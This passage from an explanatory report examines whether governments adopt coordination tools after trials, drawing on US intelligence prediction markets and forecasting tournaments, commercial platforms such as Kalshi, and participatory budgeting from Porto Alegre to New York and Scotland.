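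This suggests that 27% is too high a baseline for most coordination tools. Many of them also need a new routine, for which the US rate was 12%. That figure covers only cities that hosted a trial themselves. The US researchers did not try to count cities that acted on a trial held elsewhere, though they mention that policy leaders often look to trials in similar cities for ideas.

There are some reasons to expect adoption. A tool that helps settle a bitter dispute is less easy to forget than a letter that slightly increases payments, and it might get a mayor's personal attention. The US officials said they lacked attention from their leaders. Some politicians also want to give influence away, for instance to get around a hostile council. The Chinese record shows that governments sometimes extend major reforms after trials, but the ministries that ran those trials had the power to extend the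 reforms, which a charity or research group testing a consultation tool lacks.

The tool's supporters can improve their odds by choosing a trial that fits work the government already does. For example, a planning department that holds public consultations every month could use new software to sort the comments. This resembles changing an existing letter, for which the US adoption rate was 67%. Setting up a prediction market in a ministry that makes no formal forecasts is more like sending a new letter, for which the rate was 12%. If premises 1, 2, 4 and 5 each had an 80% chance of holding, the whole sequence would have about a 27% chance if premise 3 had a 67% chance, and about a 5% chance if premise 3 had a 12% chance.

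Fitting a tool into a familiar routine does not guarantee that governments will use its results. US intelligence agencies already had analysts writing forecasts, yet they made little use of the accurate ones from their own forecasting programmes. A familiar routine may also limit what the tool can achieve, because if the planning department was free to ignore comments before, it can still ignore them after software has sorted them. The changes that make a tool easier to adopt under premise 3 may therefore give it less influence on decisions under premise 4.

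## Prediction markets: accurate forecasts that agencies did not use

Forecasting is the most favourable case for the track-record-first argument, because a forecaster's record is easy to check. During the 2010s, US intelligence agencies ran two large forecasting programmes on the kind of question their own analysts write about. Both produced good forecasts, but analysts hardly used either.

### How prices become probabilities

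Suppose a contract trades at $0.60 and pays $1 if North Korea tests a nuclear weapon this year and nothing if it doesn't. A trader who thinks the chance is 75% expects the contract to pay $0.75 on average, so she buys, which pushes the price up. Someone who thinks the chance is 40% sells, which pushes it down. The price settles where buying and selling balance, and observers read $0.60 as a 60% chance. This reading is approximate, because fees, a shortage of traders or a wish to insure against bad news can move the price a little. Some markets use points instead of money.

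In a prediction poll, each person types in a probability, and an algorithm combines the answers. If three people say 60%, 70% and 80%, the plain average is 70%. If the third person has the best record and the algorithm counts her answer twice, the result is 72.5%. Polls are easier to run than markets because nobody has to learn to trade.

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a person who always says 50% gets 0.25.

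Suppose Ana and Ben forecast three events, and only the first happens. Ana gave them chances of 80%, 70% and 10%, so her scores are 0.04, 0.49 and 0.01, an average of 0.18. Ben leaned the same way each time but gave chances of 100%, 100% and 0%. His mistake on the second event adds a full point to his total, so his average is 0.33.

The score also rewards honesty. If Ana believes that an event has a 70% chance and says so, she can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she claims to be certain that it will happen, she can expect a worse score of 0.30.

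A single miss is weak evidence of inaccuracy, since events with a 20% chance should happen one time in five. Brooks and Rosenzweig (2021), in *Let's Bet on the Next Big Policy Crisis*, note that prediction markets did better than the polls on the 2020 US election, but failed to foresee Brexit or Donald Trump's victory in 2016 and gave a high chance of finding weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. People remember misses, and a minister who remembers Brexit may give little weight to the markets' average accuracy.

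### The Policy Analysis Market

The Pentagon's attempt to set up a prediction market ended before trading began. Its research agency, DARPA, had funded the Policy Analysis Market, which was meant to forecast political and military instability in several Middle Eastern countries. Robin Hanson helped design it. In 2003, two senators held a press conference to denounce it as a "federal betting parlor on atrocities and terrorism". The Pentagon cancelled the project the next day, and John Poindexter, who ran the office responsible for it, soon left his job.

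One objection to such a market is that somebody could bet on an assassination and then carry it out. Another is that people would profit from the misfortune of others. Better evidence of accuracy would not have answered either objection, because both are about letting people bet on deaths. According to Brooks and Rosenzweig, the agencies continued with similar projects afterwards but described them more carefully.

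### The intelligence community's market and tournament

In 2010, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, and IARPA, the agencies' research arm, opened the Intelligence Community Prediction Market on a classified network. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) gives its history. Participants traded in points to avoid conflicts of interest. About 4,300 people made some 190,000 forecasts.

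One insider estimated that analysts cited the market in only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports in total, or one or two a year. This is one person's guess, but even five times as many would be very few for a market of that size.

IARPA develops new methods but does not run them, so the market needed another organisation to run it. The National Intelligence Council, which coordinates the agencies' joint assessments, took it over at first but later handed it back. IARPA's leaders decided that operating a mature system was outside their remit, and the funding ran out in 2020. The market was mostly at level 2 on the five-level scale, with a few analysts citing it by choice. It came closest to being a standing programme while the council was in charge of it.

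IARPA also funded a four-year tournament, Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), which ended in 2015. Teams of researchers competed to find the best way of combining answers to prediction polls. The winner was the Good Judgment Project, led by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, which recruited its forecasters from the general public. It put them into teams and trained them to avoid common biases and to start from base rates, meaning how often similar events have happened. Most importantly, it gave more weight to the answers of its most accurate forecasters, whom it called superforecasters.

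Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for the company that grew out of the project, report that its best methods were 34.7% more accurate than the intelligence market on 139 questions from 2013 and 2014. These methods were between 35% and 72% more accurate than the rival teams. A more famous claim, from a 2013 newspaper column, is that the top forecasters beat analysts with access to secret intelligence by about 30%. But Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler say their company has no data comparing individual superforecasters with individual analysts. The 34.7% figure compares a poll with a market, so part of the gap may come from the method rather than the people.

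The agencies circulated Good Judgment's training material to their analysts, but none of the people whom Samotin and colleagues interviewed knew of any attempt to put the poll forecasts into finished reports. So analysts made even less use of the more accurate tool, though two cases can't establish a pattern. The difference in use may also reflect who made the forecasts, since the tournament's forecasters were outsiders while the market's were intelligence staff.

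### How strong was the market's record?

The main test of the intelligence market, published in 2018, used 99 questions drawn from 41 intelligence reports. The reports mostly expressed their forecasts in words, so five experienced analysts read them and estimated the probability each report implied. The market's forecasts were on average about 11 percentage points closer to the truth than these estimates.

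Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, pointed out a problem. The readers had also given their own forecasts, once before reading each report and once after. When he scored all of these, the market no longer stood out:

| Forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own view before reading the report | 0.194 |
| Report, as the readers interpreted it | 0.252 |
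| Readers' own view after reading the report | 0.150 |

The market and the readers' first forecasts were about equally accurate. The readers' second forecasts were more accurate than the market's, though the difference could be due to chance. Mandel suspected that the readers' own opinions had influenced how they interpreted the reports, so the study had not really tested the reports. He also noted that people on the market could choose their questions and update their forecasts whenever they liked, while ordinary analysts have to answer the questions they are given on someone else's schedule.

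The original researchers replied that a phrase such as "fair chance" has no correct numerical meaning. They argued that the reports should be judged by the forecasts readers take away from them, and that the reports did badly by that standard. They estimated that readers' own opinions explained only about 12% of the variation in their interpretations of the reports.

Both sides may be right. The market's forecasts seem to have been more accurate than the reports as people understood them, but no more accurate than the numbers experienced analysts would give if asked. Mandel wanted the agencies to settle this by giving the same questions to the market and to analysts working in the usual way, but he observed that they rarely allow such tests.

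This weakens the case against the track-record-first argument, because the argument's supporters can reply that the market never had a decisive record. The main test appeared only two years before the funding ran out, and much of the record was on a classified network where outsiders couldn't check it. The reply is less convincing for ACE, whose record was stronger and mostly public.

### What 25 insiders said

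Between June 2021 and May 2022, Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 people who had produced or used intelligence and knew about the two programmes. Their jobs ranged from regional analyst to National Security Advisor, and half had spent at least 12 years in government. The main question was how to get new forecasting projects past the research stage and make them permanent.

The researchers had drawn five possible explanations for the lack of use from earlier work on technology and bureaucracy. Each researcher coded every interview separately, and they then discussed their differences until they agreed. They counted an answer towards any explanation it seemed related to, so the average interview counted towards 1.8 explanations.

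| Explanation | Interviewees | What they typically meant |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 15 (60%) | Analysts gain nothing from using the forecasts, and no office has the job of introducing them |
| Lack of interest | 14 (56%) | Policymakers can't see what to do with a probability, and no senior official is asking for one |
| Doubt or ignorance about accuracy | 12 (48%) | People don't know how well the forecasts have done |
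| Difficulty of use | 2 (8%) | Busy analysts have no time for a new platform |
| Lack of transparency | 2 (8%) | People distrust a method they can't follow |

Chance could explain the small differences among the first three, but not the gap between them and the last two. Better software would therefore probably not have saved the market, although people might have complained more about the software if they had used it more.

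The researchers found most of their interviewees through forecasting projects or their own academic contacts, so the group may be friendlier to forecasting than intelligence staff in general. The interviewees also described what they believed had gone wrong, and they could all be mistaken. Because the main question asked for remedies, some answers are more about what might help next time than about what happened.

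Several interviewees described the market as a threat to careers. It gives a junior analyst's forecast the same standing as a senior one's. It also produces numbers that anyone can later compare with events, which one interviewee thought would worry middle managers. Others blamed the structure of the agencies, because none has the mission of introducing analytical tools across the whole community.

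The complaint about usefulness is harder to fix because a question has to be narrow to be scored. Analysts might warn in a report that a country faces more internal violence, but a market needs a question such as whether two named groups will clash before 1 January with at least 100 deaths in a week. One interviewee said that most major decisions don't depend on whether a risk is 20% or 40%. Another thought the designers had tried to make analysis "more accurate rather than more useful". Samotin and colleagues cite experiments in which small differences in probability did affect national security professionals' choices, but participants in an experiment can be shown the probability, whereas a busy official has to look for it.

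Most of those who mentioned lack of interest still thought it could be fixed. They wanted a sponsor, such as an undersecretary with a budget, or a senior reader who would insist on seeing the crowd's forecast. One suggested putting some forecasts in the President's Daily Brief, because other offices would then want their work to have the same reach. This would require convincing a few people instead of a whole profession. The researchers concluded that lack of interest at the top was probably the most basic problem, since analysts had little reason to cite forecasts their readers didn't want.

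Ten interviewees suggested that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence take ownership of the market, and eight suggested the National Intelligence Council, which had already given it up once. Sixty percent of interviewees would have required analysts to mention relevant crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement with them. Critics of that idea expected analysts to treat the requirement as a formality.

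### The case for a better track record

The track-record-first argument gets partial support from the 48% who mentioned accuracy. One analyst said of the forecasting platforms, "I truly did not know it was valuable at all", and had assumed their users were bored. Another interviewee thought the programmes had come too early, before Tetlock's 2015 book *Superforecasting* made the methods well known. Premise 2, that the right officials learn of the result and believe it, apparently failed for many people inside the organisation that had hosted the trial. By contrast, city staff in the US letter trials usually knew what their trial had found.

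So publicity might have helped. But one interviewee argued that a few stories about a forecast that changed a senior official's decision would help more than any rigorous study of accuracy. Somebody important has to use the tool before there can be such stories. If he is right, supporters need a track record of use, and a trial can't provide one by scoring more forecasts if nobody is waiting for the answers.

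### Tying forecasts to decisions

Hanson's decision markets are meant to produce forecasts that an official can act on. A city considering a bypass, for example, could use one market to forecast average commuting time with the bypass and another to forecast it without. If the prices imply 31 minutes with the bypass and 36 without, traders expect the bypass to save five minutes. Once the city decides, the market for the rejected option refunds all trades.

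The comparison can mislead. If traders think the city will build only if the economy is strong, the first price will reflect the extra traffic of a boom as well as the effect of the road. Designers can reduce this problem, for example by sometimes deciding by lottery, but few governments would agree to that for a road.

Under *futarchy*, Hanson's most ambitious proposal, elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, and the government would have to adopt any policy that the markets clearly expected to raise it. This would be level 5 on the adoption scale. Nobody could call the forecasts irrelevant, but officials would lose far more power than the intelligence market would have taken from them. Brooks and Rosenzweig also worry that companies, foreign intelligence services or officials themselves would try to manipulate any market that shaped policy. Other traders can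 limit the damage because they profit by correcting a distorted price, but a company facing a costly regulation might accept the losses from manipulating the market.

Companies and governments have been readier to ask a crowd for forecasts than to tie their decisions to the answers.

### Britain's Cosmic Bazaar and other attempts

The British government launched its own forecasting tournament, Cosmic Bazaar, in April 2020, the year the American market closed. A year later, The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* reported that 1,300 forecasters from 41 government departments and elsewhere had made more than 10,000 forecasts. The forecasters included civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies, and the questions ranged from a Chinese invasion of Taiwan to the extent of Arctic sea ice.

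Unlike the American market, Cosmic Bazaar has an institutional owner. INFER (2023), a crowd forecasting programme that supports the US government, said it was run by Britain's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, the office responsible for standards of analysis. Cosmic Bazaar had about 2,000 forecasters by then, and the two programmes were starting to compare forecasts on the same science and technology questions. In August 2024, the Cabinet Office (2024) advertised for a supplier of crowd forecasting software to help with "high priority questions related to analysis and assessment". Cosmic Bazaar appears to have reached level 3, because a government seeking a supplier four years after launch probably intends more than an experiment.

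It is less clear whether the British forecasts influence decisions. The published figures count forecasters and forecasts, and the American market also had plenty of both. Better evidence of influence would be the number of British assessments that cite the forecasts, or a decision that changed because of a forecast.

Cosmic Bazaar might also be a case of a government adopting an approach because of good results in a trial it had not hosted. British officials chose an approach similar to ACE's years after ACE's results were published, though they may have had other reasons.

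Other European governments have also tried forecasting tournaments. A post on a Canadian military forum, *Maybe the US needs it's own 'forecasting tournament'*, reproduces press coverage from about 2021 that mentions public tournaments in the Czech Republic involving several agencies, a classified one run by another European government, and others held for the Organisation for Security and Co-operation in Europe and for the Netherlands. Although that is a fair number of trials, one-off tournaments count as level 1.

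The US National Intelligence Council decided to run another pilot of crowd forecasting after earlier attempts had failed. Perry World House (2022), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, welcomed the plan. It blamed bureaucracy for the earlier failures and thought Cosmic Bazaar's success showed that change was possible. In a later memo, *Collaborative Intelligence*, the Federation of American Scientists was still urging the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to adopt crowd forecasting, more than a decade after that office helped to open the first market.

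Better forecasts can also save companies money, and Brooks and Rosenzweig list Google, Ford, Yahoo, Hewlett-Packard and Eli Lilly among the firms that have run internal prediction markets. Employees typically bet on whether a project will meet its deadline or a product will sell. But a market forecast of a 20% chance of meeting a deadline can embarrass the manager who promised to meet it, much as a scored forecast can embarrass an intelligence analyst. Brooks and Rosenzweig suggest that senior people in both companies and governments may be unwilling to accept that a crowd could judge better than they do.

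### The commercial boom

Prediction markets have since spread widely outside government. For years, US law mainly allowed small research markets such as the one in Iowa. In 2021, Kalshi opened as an exchange supervised by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal agency that regulates futures. Kalshi and its rival Polymarket now offer contracts on subjects ranging from elections to football.

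The Roosevelt Institute's *Prediction Markets Across Sports, Media, and Finance* (September 2026) measures how far prediction markets have spread. Three of the five largest American sports leagues have partnerships with the platforms. Five of the 20 largest communications companies, including the owners of Google and CNN, show the platforms' prices or use their data. Large financial firms have been more cautious, and only one of the top 20, Morgan Stanley, is materially involved. But the owner of the New York Stock Exchange announced that it would invest about $2 billion in Polymarket and now sells Polymarket data to professional traders.

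Commercial platforms offer markets on what people want to bet on, which overlaps only partly with what a government needs to know. About 80% of Kalshi's trading volume is on sport. A market on the side effects of a new farm subsidy might be very useful to an agriculture ministry but attract almost no traders. Somebody would have to pay people to forecast such questions, as IARPA paid its forecasters.

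The Roosevelt Institute argues that each new partnership makes strict regulation harder, because more firms come to depend on the markets. The boom matters for the track-record-first argument because it shows that major institutions can adopt a tool quickly when it makes them money. Coordination tools that mostly benefit the public don't have that advantage.

### Governments as regulators

Governments' dealings with prediction markets now mostly concern how to control them. *Prediction markets* (Gerlacher and Cohen, 2026) describes the basic dispute in the United States: the platforms say they offer investments and a way to hedge risks, while state gambling regulators and attorneys general say the product is gambling. How the product is classified affects whether one federal agency or 50 states will set the rules. *Wisdom of Crowds* (2026), a Georgetown University paper, notes that senators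 from both parties have challenged the CFTC's authority over these contracts.

The pressure grew in the autumn, after the CFTC proposed new rules in June. In September, *Congress Urged to Act on Prediction Markets* (Basar, 2026) reported calls for Congress to settle whether gambling law or financial law applies. Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, told PBS News that month that he wanted tighter rules too (*'We want more guardrails,' Kalshi CEO says*, 2026). In October, The Intercept's *Prediction Markets Have a Lock on the Midterms* (2026) described how election betting grew while the platforms avoided state regulation.

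Governments also have to worry that their own employees will bet on inside information. In April 2026, the CFTC announced an insider-trading case against a US service member over contracts related to Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela (cited in a review by the law firm Katten). A soldier who bets on a secret operation makes the price more accurate, but may also warn the target. The intelligence market had largely avoided this problem by using points instead of money and running on a classified network, but that meant almost no one who might have learned from it could see it.

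### Will the Federal Reserve use the prices?

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, may be the government body most likely to use commercial prediction markets. It needs to know what people expect for inflation, jobs and interest rates, and it already gets this information from surveys and financial markets. *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026) tested whether Kalshi's prices could help. Diercks works at the Federal Reserve Board, but the paper gives the researchers' views, not the Fed's.

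In forecasts of the Fed's interest rate since 2022, Kalshi's average error about 150 days before a meeting was very similar to that of professionals surveyed by the New York Fed. On the day before a meeting, the most likely outcome according to Kalshi was right every time, a statistically significant improvement on the forecast implied by interest-rate futures. Kalshi was also significantly more accurate on headline inflation than the consensus of economists surveyed by Bloomberg. It was about as accurate as the consensus on unemployment and on core inflation, which leaves out food and energy.

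Kalshi's prices may be useful even if they are only as accurate as the New York Fed's survey, because they change all day, while the survey appears about every six weeks. In the summer of 2025, the implied chance of a July rate cut rose to 25% after two Fed governors spoke, then fell after a strong jobs report. The prices also give a probability for each of a range of outcomes, including for growth and unemployment, which have no comparable options market. But the record covers only a few years, and a recession or financial crisis might expose weaknesses that haven't appeared yet.

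Supporters were quick to cite the paper. Axios' *Kalshi prediction market data earns vote of confidence in Fed paper* (2026) called it a credibility win for the industry. At a Council on Foreign Relations event, recorded in *Prediction Markets and the Public Interest*, a speaker cited it while describing the markets as a "legitimate decision-making tool". That description goes further than the evidence, because the paper tests the markets' forecasts, not their use in decisions.

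In June 2026, the Fed's new chairman, Kevin Warsh, announced five task forces, including one on the bank's use of existing data sources (Federal Reserve, *Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference*, 2026). Marquez (2026) suggested in *Will Warsh utilise prediction markets as research tool in Fed data overhaul?* that this could lead the Fed to use market prices. A task force is not adoption at any level, but the Fed has three advantages that the intelligence market lacked: its economists already track expectations as part of their jobs, they are used to working with probabilities, and the chairman wants to re-examine the data. Adding Kalshi to the Fed's sources would be more like rewording an existing letter than sending a new one, because it would change a process the Fed already has.

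Even then, the prices would probably have limited influence. A price implying a 90% chance of a rate cut shows what traders expect the Fed to do, not whether a cut would be wise. If the Fed relied on the price while traders were only trying to guess what the Fed would do, the price would no longer contain much independent information about the economy.

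## Participatory budgeting: wide spread, driven by parties and laws

Prediction markets have gained few official users, despite evidence of their accuracy. But thousands of public bodies have adopted participatory budgeting, most of them before researchers had measured its effects. Its history helps show whether governments need a track record before they adopt a coordination tool, and whether they keep using it.

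### How a budget cycle works

Most programmes run once a year, though some cities hold a round every two years or once in each mayor's term. *Participatory budgeting*, a European Parliament briefing (Kotanidis and Recchia, 2024), describes the usual steps. The government announces how much money residents may allocate, and people meet in assemblies or online to discuss what their area needs. They submit proposals, and organisers combine those that overlap. Officials then work out what each proposal would cost and remove any that are illegal, unsafe or impossible to build. Residents vote on the rest. City departments carry out the winning projects, ideally while residents check their progress.

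Barcelona set aside €30 million for its latest round, to spend between 2025 and 2027. It divided the money among districts using criteria such as income, population and area, according to Barcelona City Council's *Nearly 30,000 people take part in the prioritisation stage*. Nearly 30,000 people helped narrow down the proposals, and officials then settled the technical details. In May, 48,796 people voted in the final stage, according to the council's *Participatory Budgets to transform 76 citizen initiatives into real projects* (2025). That was nearly 9,000 more than in the previous round in 2021, but only about 3% of the city's population.

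A city usually funds the project with the most votes first and works down the list until the money runs out. Suppose a district has €500,000. A park costing €400,000 gets 900 votes, a pedestrian crossing costing €100,000 gets 850, and a playground costing €150,000 gets 800. The park and the crossing win, and people who voted only for the playground get nothing. Some cities now use counting rules that spread the money across more voters (see "Quadratic funding and voting").

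### Porto Alegre's own programme

In 1989, Porto Alegre's new Workers' Party government applied participatory budgeting to the city's investment budget, which pays for public works such as paving and schools, without running a trial first. Regional assemblies, and later assemblies on particular themes, elected delegates and the members of a council. The council then agreed a yearly investment plan with the government.

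By 1994, this plan covered 74.6% of the city's investment and 16% of its total budget, according to Tarson Nuñez's chapter in *Hope for Democracy* (Dias, 2018). The office that ran the process reported directly to the mayor and took part in every investment decision.

*The impact of participatory budgeting on health and wellbeing*, a review of evaluations, mentions reports that Porto Alegre's programme increased spending in the city's poorest areas, reduced administrative costs and improved participation. But comparing the city before and after 1989 can't show how much of this was due to the assemblies. Brazil's 1988 constitution was shifting social services to local governments, and cities were receiving more money from taxes and federal transfers. A left-wing party might also have spent more on poor neighbourhoods without asking residents to vote. Comparisons with similar cities that had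 no such programme came much later.

### From one city to almost 12,000 programmes

The Workers' Party spread participatory budgeting to other Brazilian cities. More than half of the municipalities the party won in 1992 adopted it, according to *Why has Participatory Budgeting Declined in Brazil?*, and almost all of the party's municipalities had it by 2000. Other parties also adopted it, partly because it made mayors look innovative. In 1996, UN-Habitat, the United Nations agency for cities, recognised it as good practice. Kotanidis and Recchia report that the World Bank provided over $280 million in loans and grants for related programmes in at least 15 countries between 2002 and 2016.

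Estimates of the number of participatory budgets worldwide rose quickly. In 2014, bpb, Germany's federal agency for civic education, reported a study that put the number between 1,269 and 2,778. Dias counted between 7,059 and 7,671 in 2018. *The Participatory Budgeting World Atlas* (Dias, Enríquez and Júlio, 2019) found between 11,690 and 11,825 in 71 countries.

Part of this growth came from wider searches and looser definitions. The 2019 atlas includes 1,865 cases from Japan, mostly from a scheme that lets people pay some of their local tax to another town and choose what the town spends it on. Nobody proposes projects or votes on them. Dias and colleagues themselves question whether the scheme belongs in the count.

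The next edition of the atlas covered 2020 and 2021. *Orçamentos participativos no mundo*, by Oficina, the Portuguese organisation that publishes the atlas, reports 10,081 programmes before the pandemic and 4,032 after, a fall of 60%. The first figure is not directly comparable with the 2019 total because, as Oficina's *World Atlas of Participatory Budgeting* explains, the later edition drew on contributors from 65 countries and excluded programmes that only consulted residents. The two pandemic figures come from the same edition, so the fall is probably real, though some cities may only have paused while people couldn't meet.

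### How much of the count comes from national laws

In 2019, about 58% of the programmes were in nine countries with national laws on participatory budgeting. The atlas gives these figures:

| Country | Law | Programmes |
|---|---|---|
| Peru | All regions and municipalities, 2003 | 2,089 |
| Poland | Village funds, 2009; 66 cities, 2018 | 1,840–1,860 |
| Portugal | State schools, 2017 | 1,550 |
| Indonesia | Municipalities, 2004 | 514 |
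| Ecuador | All regional and local governments, 2010 | 245 |
| South Korea | Local governments, 2011 | 243 |
| Angola | All municipalities, 2019 | 164 |
| Dominican Republic | All municipalities, 2007 | 127–135 |
| Panama | Community councils, 2009 | 1 |

Without the Japanese tax scheme, the share rises to more than two-thirds. But some programmes in these countries are voluntary. Most of the Polish cases, about 1,467, come from a fund that gives villages extra money if residents decide how to spend it. Several hundred Polish towns had also started programmes before the 2018 law required them in 66 cities.

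A law does not guarantee that participatory budgeting takes place. In Panama, Dias and colleagues found only one working programme. The count includes all 164 of Angola's municipalities, although the country passed its rules in July 2019, three months before the atlas appeared, and had no notable earlier experience. Peru has thousands of programmes, but Dias concluded in 2018 that the process there had become little more than a formality.

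The Dominican Republic provides better evidence that trials can lead to government adoption. About 120 local programmes appeared there between 1997 and 2006, so legislators had years of experience in their own country to draw on when they passed the 2007 law. Under the law, 40% of the money each municipality receives from the state should go through participatory budgeting. Most municipalities run a programme, although they face no penalty for refusing. Even so, the number of programmes was only slightly higher in 2019 than before the law.

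Presidential support achieved less in Chile, which had no such law. President Michelle Bachelet set a goal of 100 active programmes by the end of her second term in 2018, but most municipalities resisted, and the atlas recorded 38.

### Why Brazilian cities started and stopped

*Why has Participatory Budgeting Declined in Brazil?* examines which cities adopted participatory budgeting and which kept it. It covers municipalities that had more than 50,000 residents in 1996, over five mayoral terms ending in 2016. Between 1989 and 2016, 267 Brazilian municipalities had a programme for at least one term. The number with a programme at the same time peaked at 137 in 2004 and then fell.

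Having a Workers' Party mayor raised the chance that a city had a participatory budgeting programme by about 78 percentage points before 2003 and by about 35 points after. Larger cities and cities with more money per resident were also more likely to start one.

Programmes were more likely to survive in cities that devoted a larger share of their budgets to investment, although this share did not predict which cities started one. According to the researchers, investment matters for survival because it is usually the only spending residents can decide on, since wages, debt and other obligations already take up most of a city's budget. New federal rules tightened control of local finances and reserved more revenue for health and education. The researchers cite an estimate that local investment fell by 21.7% between 1998 and 2004. Cities could still pave streets, but projects that required buying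 land or finding outside money often ran past the end of the mayor's term. Residents saw projects they had voted for go unbuilt, and mayors had less to gain from continuing the programme.

Other researchers put more weight on party strategy. On this view, the Workers' Party used participatory budgeting to show that it could govern well, and needed it less after Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva won the presidency in 2002. His campaign plan included a national version, but the proposal disappeared after the election. The party had also begun to govern with centrist and centre-right allies, who were less willing to give up influence over spending.

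The study can't fully separate these explanations. Its model controls for nationwide changes between terms, but not for every lasting difference between cities. For example, cities with more investment money may also have had better administrators. Still, the number of programmes fell under mayors of all parties, and the Workers' Party's strategy alone can't easily explain that.

Adoption often did not last. Even when a mayor who already had a programme won re-election, the modelled chance of keeping it was only 29% to 41%. Re-elected mayors without a programme had an estimated 6% to 12% chance of starting one. A programme became more likely to continue with each further term it lasted.

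These findings give the track-record-first argument limited support. Programmes were most likely to last in cities that had the money to deliver what residents chose. But the study does not measure how well each programme worked, and the strongest predictor of early adoption was which party held the mayor's office.

### How Porto Alegre stopped its programme

In 2004, a coalition of 12 parties defeated the Workers' Party in Porto Alegre after promising to keep participatory budgeting, which had become too popular to oppose. The programme's track record had won over its former opponents. The new government kept the assemblies, elections and calendar, but moved the responsible office from the centre of government into one of more than 20 departments.

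The share of the city's investment covered by the plan that residents helped to write also fell, from 9.6% in 2008 to 5.4% in 2016, when the plan made up 0.6% of the total budget. Some of the problems had started under the Workers' Party. Investment of all kinds fell from 30.7% of the city's budget in 1995 to 14.7% in 2001, and a World Bank study found that the share of projects finished on schedule dropped from about 90% in the 1990s to little more than 60% in 2004.

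In March 2017, Mayor Nelson Marchezan suspended the programme after 28 years, saying the city had no money to invest. According to his figures, 91.4% of the investments planned for 2013 to 2016 had not been completed. He had a reason to choose unflattering numbers, but they continue the trend the World Bank had reported. The residents' budget council agreed to the suspension without consulting the people who had elected it. Nuñez partly blames the programme's design, which let unfinished projects pile up from year to year while residents voted for new ones.

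The results had been formally binding, which is level 5 on the adoption scale, but this had little effect once the city stopped building the projects residents chose. Checking only whether the assemblies still met would have missed most of the decline.

The number of programmes in Brazil fell by more than 80% between 2016 and 2019. Kotanidis and Recchia say that Brazil has largely abandoned the method since the 2020 municipal elections, but several large cities have kept or revived it. Porto Alegre has had a reserve for residents' projects since 2022. The city government's 2025 budget bill (Prefeitura de Porto Alegre) raised it to R$20 million, twice the first year's amount. That is about 0.16% of the city's total budget, which was about R$12.4 billion according to the city council (Câmara Municipal de Porto Alegre), and a hundredth of the share in 1994. In the foreword to the city's four-year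 plan, the *Plano Plurianual (PPA) 2026-2029*, Mayor Sebastião Melo promises to keep listening to residents through participatory budgeting "and other channels".

São Paulo's budget bill for 2026 provides R$10 million for each of the city's 32 districts, or R$320 million in all, according to the Prefeitura de São Paulo (2026). In Belo Horizonte, councillors from the left-wing PSOL to the right-wing PL sponsored a measure that could provide about R$200 million in 2026. One supporter said that participatory budgeting was ceasing to be a programme and becoming "state policy", according to *Orçamento Participativo pode ter, em 2026, cerca de R$ 200 milhões* (Câmara Municipal de Belo Horizonte, 2025). These cases suggest that the method no longer depends on a single party.

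### The best evidence came after most of the laws

The strongest evidence of benefits concerns health. Gonçalves (2014), in *The Effects of Participatory Budgeting on Municipal Expenditures and Infant Mortality*, compared Brazilian municipalities with and without participatory budgeting from 1990 to 2004. Those that used it spent a larger share of their budgets on sanitation and health, in line with residents' preferences, and their infant mortality fell.

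In a second study, which they described in Good Authority, a political science publication, researchers found that infant mortality was almost 20% lower in municipalities that had used participatory budgeting for more than eight years. For a city that would otherwise lose 20 babies per 1,000 births, that means about four fewer deaths per 1,000. The effect was stronger under Workers' Party mayors. *Public engagement for public health* (2020) also found a substantial reduction, especially where the programme was well established.

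This is much better evidence than Porto Alegre's before-and-after figures, and the effect is plausible because clean water and sewers prevent infections that kill infants. But cities did not adopt the method at random. Programmes lasted longer in cities with more money and political continuity, both of which could also reduce infant mortality. The researchers adjusted for political and economic differences, but can't rule out others, such as a mayor who was unusually committed to public health. There is less evidence of effects outside health. Open Government Partnership's *Participatory Budgeting* notes that few studies have directly measured effects on waste, fraud or accountability.

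Governments that adopted participatory budgeting in its main period of growth could not have relied on this research. By the time Gonçalves's article appeared in 2014, Brazilian adoption had been falling for a decade, and seven of the nine countries in the table above already had their laws. These governments knew of Porto Alegre's reputation, and international organisations recommended participatory budgeting to them and in some cases gave them money.

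That reputation may well have persuaded officials, but outsiders could not check how much the method had improved people's lives. Most of Brazil's programmes still disappeared after the better evidence was published.

### New York and Scotland

New York appears to be a case in which a small trial led to government adoption. In 2011, four members of the city council let residents of their districts allocate some of the capital funds each member controls. Other members followed. In 2017, according to Kotanidis and Recchia, more than 100,000 New Yorkers voted on how to spend $40 million. The following year, voters approved a change to the city charter that created a Civic Engagement Commission and required a citywide programme.

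The four members in the trial already controlled the money, an advantage that most tests of coordination tools lack. A colleague who liked the results could copy the trial without waiting for the mayor or a new law. Each member could also stop at any time, which puts the district programme at level 2 on the adoption scale.

The trial's success led to the charter change with the help of a powerful sponsor, Mayor Bill de Blasio, who had set up the body that put the question on the ballot. The change made the programme harder to abandon but gave residents little more power. The ballot question proposed a programme in which residents would make recommendations. The first citywide vote, in 2023, covered $5 million, an eighth of what council districts had offered in 2017. The city's budget was about $100 billion.

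New York's example has had limited influence elsewhere in the country. The 2019 atlas found 145 programmes in the United States, a decade after the first one began. Schools ran most of them. Local governments ran about 70, in a country with nearly 39,000 cities, counties and townships.

In the mid-2010s, the Scottish government paid for pilots, many of which let residents vote on small grants to community groups. In 2017, it agreed with COSLA, the body that represents Scottish councils, that at least 1% of council budgets should be allocated through participatory budgeting by 2021. This came to roughly £100 million a year, far more than the pilots had distributed.

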